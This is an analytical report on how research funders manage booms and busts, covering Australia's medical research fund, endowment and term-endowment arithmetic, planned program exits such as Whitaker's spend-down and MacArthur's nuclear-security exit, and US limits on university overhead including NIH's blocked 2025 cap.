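Australia owns its Medical Research Future Fund outright. According to the Australian Department of Finance, the government put A$20 billion into the fund between 2015 and 2020, mostly from savings elsewhere in the health budget. Each year an independent board sets the most that ministers may withdraw, though they can spend less. The board must try to preserve the A$20 billion over the long term, without adjusting it for inflation, and to limit swings in the maximum from year to year.

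This rule produced a shortfall almost at once. The government had intended the fund to provide A$1 billion a year by 2022–23, according to the Australian Society for Medical Research's *Investment Funds Legislation Amendment Bill 2021* (2021). But the fund earned only 0.2 percent in the year to June 2020, which left it with just 3 percent more than the government had put in. Because the board had to protect the original capital, it could spend little. Research Australia (2021), an alliance that lobbies for health research, records that the board set the 2021–22 maximum that October, and that the government announced a A$172.5 million top-up in December. Simpson (2026), an official in the health department, confirms that the government covered shortfalls in both 2021–22 and 2022–23. Medical research therefore still depended on the yearly budget, which the fund was supposed to prevent.

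In August 2021 the government proposed limiting the fund's payments to a fixed maximum of A$650 million a year, which ministers could later change by regulation. *Investment Funds Legislation Amendment Bill 2021*, a briefing for members of parliament by Beard, Ferris and colleagues, explains that the government also planned to let the fund take more investment risk to increase its expected earnings. Researchers welcomed predictable payments but worried that the fund's capital could be spent. Research Australia warned that ministers could in theory spend all of it, and AAHMS, the national academy of health and medical sciences, wanted A$650 million to be a minimum that rose with inflation. The bill lapsed when the government called an election in April 2022, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Proposed changes to the Medical Research Future Fund Act 2015* (2022).

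Ministers still held spending at A$650 million. Better returns let the board raise the maximum withdrawal to A$870 million in 2023–24 and A$973 million in 2024–25, but the government withdrew A$650 million each year, leaving A$543 million unused over the two years. By December 2025 the fund held A$25.3 billion. Laboratories had the steady income the bill was meant to provide, but inflation was reducing its value every year.

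The Parliamentary Budget Office's *Alternative MRFF disbursements allocated to the ten year medical research plan* (2025) projects how the fund would grow under different levels of spending, starting from A$24.1 billion in June 2025. The last column shows these projections adjusted for inflation of 2.5 percent a year.

| Yearly spending (A$) | Balance in June 2036 (A$ billion) | Balance in 2025 prices (A$ billion) |
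|---|---|---|
| 650 million | 35.4 | 27.0 |
| 750 million | 33.9 | 25.8 |
| 1 billion | 30.1 | 23.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 24.1 | 18.4 |

The Parliamentary Budget Office calls annual spending of A$1.4 billion the break-even level because it would leave the fund's balance unchanged before inflation. After inflation, the fund would lose about a quarter of its value. Spending about A$900 million a year would roughly preserve its purchasing power, so the government could have spent more than A$650 million a year without shrinking the fund in real terms.

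The Australian government has agreed to increase spending from its medical research fund each year, up to A$1 billion by 2030–31, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Budget 2026-27*. Hunter Medical Research Institute's *Federal Budget investment in medical research is good news for regional communities* puts spending at only about A$745 million in 2029–30. That leaves an increase of A$255 million, or 34 percent, for the last year. Because four-year grants are paid in instalments, this increase would more than double the money for new awards. It also falls after the next federal election, due by 2028. Five equal increases of A$70 million would reach the same level more gradually. The fund could afford them, since the board has already approved up to A$1.1 billion for 2026–27.

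### Norway's abolished fund

Norway created a research and innovation fund in 1999. The government kept the capital on deposit with the state and spent the interest on research, so the income depended on interest rates instead of share prices. In its 2012 budget the government wound up the fund and replaced the income with ordinary yearly appropriations.

Researchers lost the separate source of income, though they did not necessarily lose money that year. Abolishing the fund was fairly easy because the capital was money that one part of the government owed to another. A government that wants its endowment to outlast it could give the capital to an independent foundation, as a private donor would. Few finance ministries are likely to agree, since they would give up control of the money for good.

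### What permanent income costs

To spend $1 billion a year indefinitely, a program needs an endowment of about $22 billion if it pays out 4.5 percent a year, or $29 billion if it pays out 3.5 percent. Endowing NIH's whole 2026 budget of $47.2 billion would take more than $1 trillion.

These sums only keep spending level with inflation. To let it grow, the fund has to reinvest some of its returns, and the capital it needs is

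K = S / (r − g)

where S is the first year's spending, r is the return after inflation and g is the promised real growth. With a 4.5 percent return, $1 billion a year growing by 2 percent in real terms takes $40 billion, nearly twice as much as level spending. A fund that earns less than it assumed faces the same problem. If returns average 3.5 percent after inflation and the fund keeps paying 4.5 percent of its capital, its spending loses about 1 percent of its value every year.

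Few targeted programs can raise this much money, and those that can may have better uses for it than an endowment. A donor with $22 billion could spend $1 billion a year forever or about $2.8 billion a year for ten years. Spending the money over ten years is better if the problem is urgent or if researchers might solve it within a generation. A permanent fund also commits future spending to a subject chosen today. Medicine is broad enough that HHMI can keep moving to new questions, but the trustees of a narrow fund may have to choose between supporting a fading field and persuading a court to change the fund's purpose.

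### Term endowments and endowed posts

A term endowment pays for research over a fixed number of years and uses up its capital by the end. It works like a mortgage in reverse, because each payment combines investment returns with some of the original sum. To spend S a year for n years, the fund needs

K = S × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] / r

The table shows the capital needed to provide $1 billion a year, adjusted for inflation. A return of 4.5 percent usually requires a large holding of shares, while 2 percent is closer to what a cautious fund might earn from bonds.

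| Length of support | Capital at a 4.5% real return ($ billion) | Capital at a 2% real return ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| 20 years | 13.0 | 16.4 |
| 30 years | 16.3 | 22.4 |
| Forever | 22.2 | 50.0 |

Ten years of support costs about a third as much as permanent support. As with Germany's ten-year pact, students who enroll at the start can see what funding will be available when they finish.

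A short-lived fund has less time to recover from a crash. If a ten-year fund lost 30 percent of its capital at the start and kept spending $1 billion a year, it would run out after about six and a half years. A short-lived fund should therefore hold much safer investments than HHMI does. It can afford to, because the table shows that safe investments raise the cost of ten years of support by only 14 percent, while they more than double the cost of a permanent endowment.

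A term endowment also needs a plan for its last years, or every laboratory it supports will lose that funding at once. The same is true of foundations that decide to spend all their capital.

Another partial form is the endowed post, in which a donor gives a university enough capital to pay one researcher's salary permanently, and the researcher competes for grants to cover the rest of the work. At a payout of 4.5 percent, a post that costs $100,000 a year needs about $2.2 million. In the earlier example of a field with 1,000 researchers and a $100 million budget, endowing 100 posts would cost $222 million, more than twice the field's annual budget.

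Endowed posts would protect only a tenth of the researchers, but if they go to experienced scientists who train others, the field keeps people who can teach and rebuild after a cut. Endowed posts also reduce the number of senior scientists on soft money.

The main weakness of endowed posts is that a university can assign one to a professor it already employs and spend the salary money this frees elsewhere. The donor can require a new position and specify what the university must provide, such as laboratory space. The agreement should also define the subject broadly, since a post can last for a century and its holders will need to adapt as the science changes.

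## Planning how a program ends

Unless a program has a permanent endowment, its money will one day stop, and many funders choose the date in advance. A sunset clause ends a program or grant on a stated date unless someone deliberately renews it. Supporters must therefore justify another term, whereas a program without the clause continues until someone finds the will to close it. A sunset clause also makes it cheaper to try something new, because the funder knows how long it could be paying for a mistake.

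A sunset clause alone tells laboratories when the bust will come but does not soften it, because they still get full funding until the last day and nothing afterward. Knowing the date helps only if people act on it early, and a laboratory head who expects a renewal has good reason to keep hiring. The funder therefore also needs a transition plan.

The plan should begin with early notice. People make long commitments based on a grant, and the longest is usually a doctorate, so students need to know the end date before they enroll. The funder can then reduce its support gradually. Both measures depend on the funder staying solvent, so they could not have helped the grantees of the FTX Future Fund, which funded AI safety research and collapsed within days in 2022.

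The plan should also name who will take over whatever remains when the funding ends. Senior staff need an employer, data need an archive that can afford to maintain them, and equipment needs an owner who will pay for repairs. Some groups may need bridge funding until a new funder's first grant arrives.

Even a good plan will leave some hard cases, such as a student six months from finishing or a trial with patients still in treatment. If the funder has no rule for exceptions, every grantee will ask for more time and the best-connected will probably get it. A workable rule might allow one extension of up to 12 months, only to finish work already under way, and cap the total cost of extensions at 5 percent of the program's last full budget.

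### A taper for a $100 million program

Suppose a program spends $100 million a year. A fifth of this supports 400 doctoral students at $50,000 each, and the rest pays 800 researchers at $100,000 each. Degrees take four years, and 100 students begin each year. The program is fully funded through year 4 and admits no students after that. It then spends $75 million in year 5, $50 million in year 6, $25 million in year 7 and nothing in year 8, cutting the numbers of students and researchers in proportion.

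| Year students begin | Students | Finish with the taper | Finish if funding stops after year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 or later | none admitted | – | – |

The tapered budget pays for 300 students in year 5, 200 in year 6 and 100 in year 7, which is exactly how many remain as each group graduates. A sudden stop would leave 300 of the 400 students without support. The taper works only if admissions close before year 5. A student who began in year 5 would still need support in year 8, when there is none, and would meanwhile take a place from someone who could have finished.

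The taper costs $150 million more than stopping after year 4, so part of its advantage comes from the extra money. For a fairer comparison, suppose the funder spent the same total by continuing at $100 million in year 5, spending $50 million in year 6 and then stopping. Then 300 students could finish, 100 fewer than with the taper.

A funder that cares only about students can protect them for much less. Students still enrolled after year 4 need 600 more student-years of support, which costs $30 million. But they also need supervisors and working laboratories, which a student fund doesn't provide. The other $120 million of the taper keeps those laboratories running and gives researchers time to find new jobs, because the program lets 200 of them go each year for four years instead of 800 at once.

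Longer degrees need earlier notice. With the same taper, a student who needs six years must begin by year 2 to finish in year 7. Admissions would have to close three years before the first budget cut, while the program still looked healthy.

### Fixed terms at the Engineering Research Centers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has run one of the longest trials of fixed terms. Its Engineering Research Centers bring university engineers from several disciplines together with companies. The first centers opened in 1985 with five-year awards and no clear end date. According to the ERC Association's *NSF Program Management*, a history of the program, the White House budget office asked for an end point, and NSF chose 11 years, later shortened to 10, with renewal reviews in the third and sixth years.

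Centers that failed a review lost funding gradually over two years, to protect their students. Successful centers at first had no such phase-out, and NSF discovered in 1990 that few of them were preparing to leave the program. Most directors expected to win a second award, believing that no new proposal could compete with a decade of achievements. But of the 13 centers in the first four yearly classes that were eligible to compete again, ten did and only three won. Only one of the three, at MIT, completed another full term.

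NSF responded by requiring centers to plan for operating without its funding. From 1994 it also reduced their support in each of the last two years, at first to about 80 percent of the previous year's amount and, under a later policy, to 67 percent. Graduate students who were finishing their dissertations had first claim on this money. At the 67 percent rate, a center that received $4.2 million in its last full year would get $2.8 million, then $1.9 million, then nothing. The final cut is still 45 percent of the original amount. This may be why many directors objected to the "sudden cessation of funding" in a later survey, even though most of them had had their funding tapered.

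*Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (Williams and Lewis, 2010) gives the best evidence on what happened to the centers after their terms ended. The survey covered all 33 centers that had reached that point, and 26 responded. Twenty-seven of the 33 were still operating, but more than 80 percent had less money than before. The median surviving center had about $2 million a year from all sources. Sixty-two percent had fewer faculty, and 57 percent had fewer graduate students.

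The survey is weak evidence that the taper and the planning rules helped centers survive. Six of the 14 centers in the first four classes closed, while all 19 later centers survived. But the later centers had lost their NSF money more recently, some only two years before the survey. The classes of 1987 and 1988 also went through the full taper, and three of their five centers closed. One of the six closures was hardly a failure, since the MIT center merged into its successor.

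University support may have mattered more. The history records what universities gave to 12 of the 14 early centers after NSF funding ended. Eight got no direct money, and four of those had closed by 2010. The other four received university or state money or a promise of matching funds. Williams and Lewis list all four as active, though a 2005 NSF survey had recorded one, at Minnesota, as closed. This is weak evidence because there were so few centers, and universities may have backed the ones most likely to last. At Maryland, the state legislature had granted a permanent $600,000 a year while NSF was still funding the center, which was later one of the largest still operating. At Colorado, the university took royalties that had been going to the center, which then disbanded.

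Changing direction at the end seems to have been risky. Eight of the ten most successful centers had planned to carry on as they were, compared with three of the eight that struggled most. But some centers could have planned to change because they were already in trouble. More than a third of the surviving centers didn't begin planning until their last two or three years of funding. The ERC Association's *Graduation and Sustainability Strategies* now advises centers to start planning by year 3 and to have a business plan by year 5.

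### The Whitaker Foundation's spend-down

A spend-down is a plan to spend all of a foundation's capital by a set date. Few foundations choose this, since most are meant to last forever. Uncas Whitaker, an engineer who made a fortune from electrical connectors, left money for a foundation when he died in 1975. He asked it to spend everything within 40 years but did not require this, according to Duke University's *Whitaker Foundation and Helen F. Whitaker Fund (1975–2006)*. The foundation closed after 31 years, having awarded $825 million to colleges and universities, mostly to build up biomedical engineering.

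The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise* (2006) describes how a foundation prepared to close. The board began discussing closure in 1990, which gave it more than 15 years to plan. In the mid-1990s, the foundation's officers started asking other funders to take an interest in its field, and later in the decade they announced the shutdown to universities and at scientific conferences. The foundation moved its investments from shares to corporate bonds and then to government bonds to protect its final years from a market crash. It announced its last round of grants in 2003 and spent the remaining time managing existing ones.

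The foundation also required universities to match its grants, or come close. This made them pay for part of each new department before the outside money ended, so closing the department later would mean abandoning their own investment. At the University of Pennsylvania, a $14 million award came with $42.8 million from the university, according to Penn Today's *Whitaker Foundation Announces $14 Million Grants To Support Research, Education In Penn*. A matching figure can overstate the commitment if it includes money the university would have spent anyway. A funder that wants departments to last should ask for permanent posts as well as matching money.

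In 2003, five universities shared $17 million of the final money for buildings, according to Purdue University's *Purdue BME Receives Special $5M Award from Whitaker Foundation* (2003). A building can help a department last, but its running costs begin just as the funder leaves, so the university should agree in advance to pay them.

By most measures the field survived well. The number of biomedical engineering departments in the United States more than tripled between 1991 and 2006. NIH created an institute for biomedical imaging and engineering in 2000, and by 2006 the institute was awarding $270 million a year in grants, compared with Whitaker's peak of about $60 million. HHMI and the Wallace H. Coulter Foundation also made grants in the field.

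At the time, however, the Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation* warned of a "gaping financial hole". The foundation's president, Peter Katona, admitted to The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he was sometimes anxious about the many people it had helped to train. His staff pointed to an official forecast that bioengineering jobs would grow by 31 percent by 2012, but a forecast of total jobs does not show how many graduates will compete for them.

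A spend-down always risks training too many people, because a foundation that spends its capital quickly creates its own boom. During the stock market rise of the 1990s, Whitaker could fund almost every highly rated proposal it received. The foundation avoided much of the usual bust because larger funders arrived before it left.

The Coulter Foundation gave nine universities fixed-term grants for biomedical engineering and then endowed the program at six of them. One of the six, Case Western Reserve University, had a grant from 2006 to 2011 and announced a $20 million endowment, which provides $900,000 a year at a payout of 4.5 percent. A funder can therefore use a fixed term as a trial and then permanently support the programs that did best.

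### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation had no such successor. It had supported research and advocacy on reducing nuclear risks since the 1980s. From 2014 to 2020 it gave an average of about $15 million a year, out of roughly $47 million from all private donors, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022). Several organizations depended on it and had few other large donors.

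The MacArthur Foundation decided to leave at the end of 2020. Its report *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* explains that it saw no way to reach its program's ambitious goals in the time available. It then spent about $30 million on a final round of "capstone" grants, averaging about $10 million a year, and made its last payments at the end of 2023, according to the foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. Support therefore fell by about a third, stayed at that level for three years and then stopped, so the largest cut came at the end.

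About half of the capstone's main grants, $12.8 million, gave flexible support to ten organizations that the rest of the field relied on. An evaluation commissioned by the MacArthur Foundation, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), found that all ten had tried to raise other money and nearly half had secured some. Most were anxious but hopeful, a couple were confident, and a couple thought they or the field were in crisis.

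These results are milder than the "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" that Toma had predicted with very high confidence. But the evaluators finished their interviews in July 2024, about seven months after the last payments, when many grantees could still have been spending the money. Toma had also expected the funding gap to be only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on global risks, planned to give about $10 million. The size of the total gap doesn't show which organizations lose funding, since a new donor may choose different ones.

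MacArthur closed several large programs within a few years, and grantees told Inside Philanthropy that the nuclear field was having the hardest time (*After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*). The field had already lost another major supporter, the Hewlett Foundation. According to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), Hewlett meant the nuclear program it started in 2008 to be temporary but set no end date, extended it in 2011 and made its last grants in 2014.

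MacArthur's staff concluded that a funder should make a concrete plan for ending a program when the program starts. Their program was time-limited from the beginning, but it still ended earlier than they had intended. When a donor that supplies a third of a field's money leaves, the remaining donors would have to give about half as much again to replace it, so grantees cannot simply turn to other donors. Such a donor needs to recruit successors before it announces an end date, or reduce its funding slowly enough for the field to shrink without losing its best people.

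### A schedule written into law

The BRAIN Initiative, an NIH program that develops tools for studying the brain, shows that a funding schedule can cause problems even when it is known in advance. Part of the program's money came from the 21st Century Cures Act, which provided uneven yearly amounts that ended in 2026. Its base funding came from the ordinary budgets of ten NIH institutes. The table uses figures from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

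| Fiscal year | Cures Act ($ million) | Base ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 152 | 468 | 620 |
| 2023 | 450 | 230 | 680 |
| 2024 | 172 | 230 | 402 |
| 2025 | 91 | 230 | 321 |
| 2026 | 195 | 234 | 429 |
| 2027, if the base stays level | 0 | 234 | 234 |

When the program's Cures Act money rose by $298 million in 2023, Congress cut its base funding by $238 million. Four-fifths of the temporary increase replaced ordinary funding, and the program grew by only $60 million. Congress did not restore the base funding when the temporary money fell in 2024, so the program lost 41 percent of its budget in one year. A funder that adds temporary money to someone else's program should require the program's regular funder to maintain its contribution.

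The schedule made matters worse. The law provided $908 million over the last four years. The same sum could have tapered from about $363 million in 2023 to $272 million in 2024, $182 million in 2025 and $91 million in 2026. With the base funding in the table, the total would have fallen by about $91 million a year, and the largest yearly drop would have been 28 percent. The actual schedule cut the budget sharply, raised it again in 2026 and set up a drop of 45 percent for 2027. Because earlier grants are paid first from each budget, new grants are likely to fall by even more.

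In spring 2026, 150 organizations asked Congress for $468 million for 2027, enough to fill the gap, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. A former adviser to the program told the magazine that the end of the Cures Act money was no surprise. The Stand Up for Science Foundation reported that NIH's 2027 budget was still unsettled in November. Meanwhile, the program was giving applicants less time to prepare. They had about a month for one new grant competition, a timeline that a former grantee called "crazy" in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026).

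The 2009 stimulus had a simpler design. It gave NIH $10.4 billion over two years, including money for buildings, or about 17 percent on top of its regular budget, and everyone knew the end date from the start. Because there was no taper, the money suited work that could finish in two years, such as buying equipment or completing an existing project, but was badly suited to taking on new doctoral students. If NIH had spent $4.5 billion in the first year on new four-year grants paid in instalments, the grants would have cost $18 billion, and half of that would have had to come from later budgets.

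The earlier comparison of stimulus projects with NIH's regular ones covers only papers, so we can't use it to learn how many people hired with stimulus money found other work when the money ended.

### Early departures, disbelief and fundraising

Announcing an end date may drive good people away before the money runs out, since those with the best prospects elsewhere can leave first. Some evidence comes from the engineering centers, 57 percent of which had trouble keeping faculty committed during the transition. Many professors lost interest once the large blocks of funding shrank. A field can also lose the newcomers that the funder spent its last years recruiting. In the nuclear field, a few grantees told the MacArthur Foundation's evaluators that women and people of color who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

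Funding was falling at the same time, so the announcement itself may not have caused the departures. Secrecy would only postpone the problem and leave people less time to prepare. A funder can instead offer key researchers a bonus for staying until the end. In the $100 million example, paying 100 of them 20 percent of a year's salary would cost $2 million.

Grantees may also refuse to believe the end date, as the first engineering center directors did. They had some reason for doubt, since funders do extend programs, as Hewlett did in 2011. Watching others fail changed minds, because no center after the first class won a second award. Williams and Lewis found that later centers began looking for other money sooner. A second competition is a particularly harmful exception, because everyone who hopes to win it has a reason to delay other plans. A funder that wants to allow one could hold it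 several years before the end, so that the losers still have time to prepare. Starting the taper on schedule also makes the end date more believable.

The opposite danger is that grantees take the end date so seriously that they spend their last years raising money. After NSF left, leaders of the engineering centers spent much more time pursuing funds and less on research and teaching. Most centers also took on more short-term, applied projects, because companies were reluctant to pay for fundamental research. Early notice is meant to prompt some fundraising, but the funder can do part of it more efficiently. Whitaker's officers approached other foundations on behalf of a whole field, so each laboratory didn't have to make the same introduction.

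It is difficult to judge any of these plans by its results, because funders choose which fields to enter and when to leave. Biomedical engineering was about to grow rapidly when Whitaker decided to spend everything. Shu Chien, a bioengineer at the University of California at San Diego, thought the field would have developed without the foundation, but 20 years later. The engineering centers in the survey had all passed two demanding reviews, and eight weaker centers had already lost their funding. Nuclear security had few donors and had already lost some. If Whitaker and MacArthur had exchanged exit plans, biomedical engineering would probably still have done better than nuclear security.

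A large funder could test its exit plans more directly by randomly assigning similar grants to a two-year or four-year taper with the same total funding. It could then count how many students finished and how many researchers were still in the field five years later.

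## Limiting overhead and grant-paid salaries

A university can cope with the end of a program more easily if fewer of its costs depend on grants. American funding rules often encourage universities to depend on grants more, because the government repays part of the cost of new research buildings and pays overhead on any salary charged to a grant. A funder can weaken these incentives by limiting what it pays, but a sudden limit takes away money that universities have already committed to buildings and staff.

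### How universities charge overhead

Each American university negotiates an overhead rate with one federal agency, usually the health department, and other agencies generally apply the same rate. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026) explains that negotiators determine which facilities and administrative costs support research. The rate lasts two to four years.

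The university adds this percentage to a grant's eligible direct costs, which are the costs of a particular project, such as researchers' pay and supplies. Equipment, rent, tuition, fellowships and most of the money in large payments to partner institutions are not eligible. At a rate of 50 percent, the university receives 50 cents in overhead for every eligible dollar, so overhead is at most a third of the grant.

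Most institutions that NIH funds have overhead rates between 50 and 70 percent, with an average of 58 percent. Because these rates don't apply to some direct costs, overhead averages 42 percent of all direct costs. For example, if a 58 percent rate applies to $720,000 of a project's $1 million in direct costs, the institution receives about $418,000 for overhead. In fiscal 2025, $9.5 billion of the $34 billion that NIH awarded, or 28 percent, went to overhead.

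### Why overhead can feed a boom

Alberts and colleagues identify two incentives for universities to expand. The first is that a university can include the cost of repaying loans for new buildings when it calculates its overhead rate. A university that borrows $100 million for a laboratory building at 5 percent interest over 30 years owes $6.5 million a year. If the scientists in the building bring in $20 million a year of eligible direct costs, a 55 percent overhead rate produces $11 million, which covers the loan payment and leaves $4.5 million for running the building. If those scientists lose their grants, the university loses the $11 million but still owes the $6.5 million.

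The second incentive is to move salaries onto grants. *Expansion fever and soft money plague the biomedical research enterprise* (Bourne, 2018) reports that universities paid roughly 75 percent of professors' salaries in the 1970s. Suppose a university pays that share of a $200,000 salary. If it cuts its share to 25 percent, it saves $100,000 and collects another $55,000 in overhead on the salary it has moved to grants. That $155,000 would pay the university's share of the salaries of three more professors on the same terms, not counting the cost of setting up their laboratories. All of them would need grants to cover most of their pay.

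Both practices worked well for universities while NIH's budget was growing. But Bourne calculates that the flat years that followed reduced the doubling to a real increase of only 14 percent between 1999 and 2015, much less than universities had built for. As grants became harder to win, universities made scientists raise more of their own pay, which moved the risk from the institutions to the scientists. *Five suggestions for substantial NIH reforms* compares the result to the recent financial crisis, because universities had speculated on continued growth.

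### Four ways to limit the incentives

Alberts and colleagues want the government to reconsider whether it should fully repay building loans, pay overhead on professors' salaries, and let grants cover a professor's entire salary. They would phase in the changes over about ten years, on a published timetable, because they expect some short-term damage. In a 2010 editorial, Alberts suggested that institutions should pay at least half of each lead scientist's salary, also after a ten-year phase-in, and that those with many grant-funded posts might receive less overhead instead of more.

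Bourne puts more of the responsibility on universities, since they decide how much to build and how to pay their professors. But a university that acts alone gives up income its competitors keep. A funder can avoid this problem by applying the same limit to every university it supports.

| Tool | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the rate | Overhead paid on each eligible dollar | Removes income faster than universities can reduce their costs |
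| Cap on the rate's yearly growth | How quickly new costs can raise the rate | Lets overhead keep growing with the number of grants |
| Exclusion of building debt | Repayment of loans for new laboratories | Favors universities with rich donors |
| Salary-share limit | The part of a scientist's pay that grants may cover | Universities with little other income may employ fewer scientists |

Excluding building debt affects construction most directly. In the example, the university would have to cover $6.5 million a year from gifts, tuition or other income, so it would have more reason to ask whether it needs the building. To avoid a shock, the funder could exclude only loans taken out after a stated date. It would also need a rule for rented laboratories, or universities might rent new space and charge the rent to their grants.

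### Comparing the limits on $100 million

Suppose a university has $100 million a year of eligible direct costs and a 55 percent overhead rate, so it receives $55 million in overhead. The table compares a sudden 15 percent cap, the same cap introduced over ten years, and a limit that lets the rate rise by no more than half a percentage point a year. In the table, direct costs stay level, and under the growth limit the rate rises as fast as allowed.

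| Policy | Overhead in year 1 ($ million) | Year 5 | Year 10 | Ten-year total compared with a steady 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate stays at 55% | 55 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Sudden 15% cap | 15 | 15 | 15 | −400 |
| 15% cap phased in | 51 | 35 | 15 | −220 |
| Growth limit | 55.5 | 57.5 | 60 | +27.5 |

The sudden cap costs the university $40 million a year, or 26 percent of the $155 million it used to receive. At the new rate, the funder could use the savings to pay for almost $35 million of extra direct research costs. But the university would still have to maintain its buildings and repay its loans, so the sudden cap would cause the kind of shock that a growth limit is meant to prevent.

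The growth limit matters only when costs rise, so it doesn't reduce what the university already receives. If new laboratories would otherwise push the rate from 55 to 60 percent at once, the university has to wait ten years for the full increase and gives up $22.5 million in the meantime. That loss is a modest reason to build less, and the university knows about it before it borrows.

A growth limit does not cap total overhead, which can still rise sharply during a boom. If eligible direct costs doubled to $200 million in five years, overhead would rise to $115 million, even with the limit in force. A funder that wants to slow construction would therefore also need a slower ramp-up or an exclusion for building debt.

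The limit can also make a bust worse. If the university's eligible direct costs fall by 10 percent and its overhead costs stay at $55 million, it needs a rate of 61 percent to recover them. The limit would allow only 55.5 percent, which would bring in $50 million. A funder could suspend the limit when a university's grants shrink, but only for buildings that are already several years old. Otherwise the exception would protect universities that had just overbuilt.

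### What a salary limit would cost

Salary limits already exist in some fields. NSF normally pays no more than two months of a senior scientist's salary a year across all its grants. This limit is easier for departments that teach many undergraduates, because tuition helps pay their professors. Medical schools have fewer students and rely more on grants.

Suppose a medical school employs 100 professors at $200,000 each and grants cover 75 percent of their pay. The school pays the remaining $5 million a year. If grants could cover at most 50 percent, the school would have to pay $10 million. It would also lose $2.75 million in overhead, assuming a 55 percent rate, leaving it $7.75 million a year worse off. If it could still spend only $5 million on salaries, it could employ only 50 professors.

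A ten-year phase-in would add $775,000 to this cost each year and let the school shrink partly by not replacing professors who leave. If 3 percent of the professors left each year and the school hired nobody, 74 would remain after ten years. Their salaries would still cost the school $7.4 million, so even a slow change would require new money or some layoffs.

In return, a professor who lost all grant support would lose half a salary instead of three-quarters. Universities would also have more reason to be careful about creating new posts, since each would cost them $100,000 a year instead of $50,000. The limit should apply to all outside grants combined. Otherwise, a university could use several funders' contributions to pay a whole salary.

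### The administrative cap of 1991

In 1991, after a scandal over Stanford University's overhead charges, the United States government permanently capped the administrative part of universities' overhead rates at 26 percent of eligible direct costs. Universities with higher administrative costs have had to pay the difference themselves. The government did not cap the part of the rate that pays for facilities.

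The cap was still in force when the NIH doubling began, but it did not prevent a surge in laboratory construction. This is unsurprising, because the cap left the reward for building unchanged. It also did not lastingly reduce total overhead. The study of NIH-funded institutions cited by the Congressional Research Service found that overhead had stayed fairly constant as a share of direct costs over recent decades. Overhead might have risen without the cap.

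No study seems to have shown that limiting the growth of overhead softened a bust. Alberts and colleagues based their proposals on the incentives that the rules create, and nobody has tested the proposals. The 1991 cap could provide some evidence, because it applied to universities but not to hospitals or independent research institutes. Economists could compare how much each group built during the doubling and how many scientists it lost afterward, though the groups also differ in other ways.

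### NIH's attempt at a sudden cap

On Friday, February 7, 2025, NIH announced that it would pay no more than 15 percent in overhead, starting the following Monday. For universities, the cap covered existing grants as well as new ones. An economic study cited by the Congressional Research Service estimated that a 15 percent rate would reduce most universities' NIH funding by 15 to 20 percent if direct costs stayed the same. That reduction is less than the 26 percent in the example, partly because universities charge overhead on only some of their direct costs.

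States, universities and medical associations sued at once. A federal court in Massachusetts permanently blocked the cap on April 4, 2025, and an appeals court upheld that decision on January 5, 2026. According to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that represented some of the plaintiffs, the two main grounds were that Congress had forbidden NIH to abandon negotiated rates and that NIH's own rules allowed exceptions only for a single grant or a class of grants. The rules also required NIH to announce a change in a separate step before putting it into effect.

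The administration did not appeal to the Supreme Court within the 90 days allowed. It also dropped its appeals over similar caps at NSF and the Departments of Energy and Defense, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case, Leaving Injunction in Place*. Because the courts kept all four caps from taking effect, the caps provide no evidence about how universities would have adjusted.

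Congress first blocked changes to NIH's overhead system in 2018, after the first Trump administration proposed a cap of 10 percent of the total grant, and it renewed the ban for fiscal 2026. Under the text in AAU's *Indirect Costs FY26 Language*, NIH must apply the overhead rules as it did in mid-2017 and may not spend money even to develop a different approach. NIH therefore cannot adopt a new overhead formula by itself, or even prepare a slow phase-in. The ban concerns overhead, so it probably does not cover limits on the share of a salary that grants may pay.

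### The FAIR model

Research associations proposed the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model in 2025 as a substitute for the 15 percent cap. *Congress Pushes Back on Trump Indirect Cost Caps* (Zhang, 2026) describes how it would replace negotiated rates with two categories of costs. Universities would calculate in dollars most costs they can link to a project, such as laboratory space and safety compliance. General costs, such as human resources and purchasing, could take up to 15 percent of the total award.

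A 15 percent cap on general costs alone differs greatly from a 15 percent cap on all overhead. Suppose $100 million of direct costs requires $30 million of project-linked support. General costs could add another $22.9 million, or 15 percent of the $152.9 million total. Overhead would then be $52.9 million, close to the $55 million that the university receives at a 55 percent rate.

FAIR would show more clearly what overhead pays for, but its 15 percent limit does not apply to facilities, so it would do little to discourage building. The White House budget office warns that FAIR might increase payments to large institutions and leave the system as complex as before (Zhang, 2026, *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*).

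When the administration proposed the 15 percent cap again for fiscal 2027, Susan Collins and Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican senators who lead on health spending, rejected it and preferred to consider FAIR, according to Roll Call's *Senators spurn budget request for NIH overhead cost cap* (2026). The associations want a two-year transition, with the present system staying in place until every agency is ready. Congress has set a similar condition for the Defense Department. A provision reproduced in APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026) bars the department from changing overhead rates until it has developed a model that lowers them and planned enough time for institutions to adapt.

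### Developments since September 2026

The administration also tried a less direct approach in May 2026, when the White House budget office proposed a rule that would keep negotiated overhead rates but favor applicants with lower ones when proposals are otherwise equal. The rule would also stop grants from covering some costs, such as journal subscriptions, without prior approval. A university might accept a lower rate to win more grants, though it could not easily predict how much this would help.

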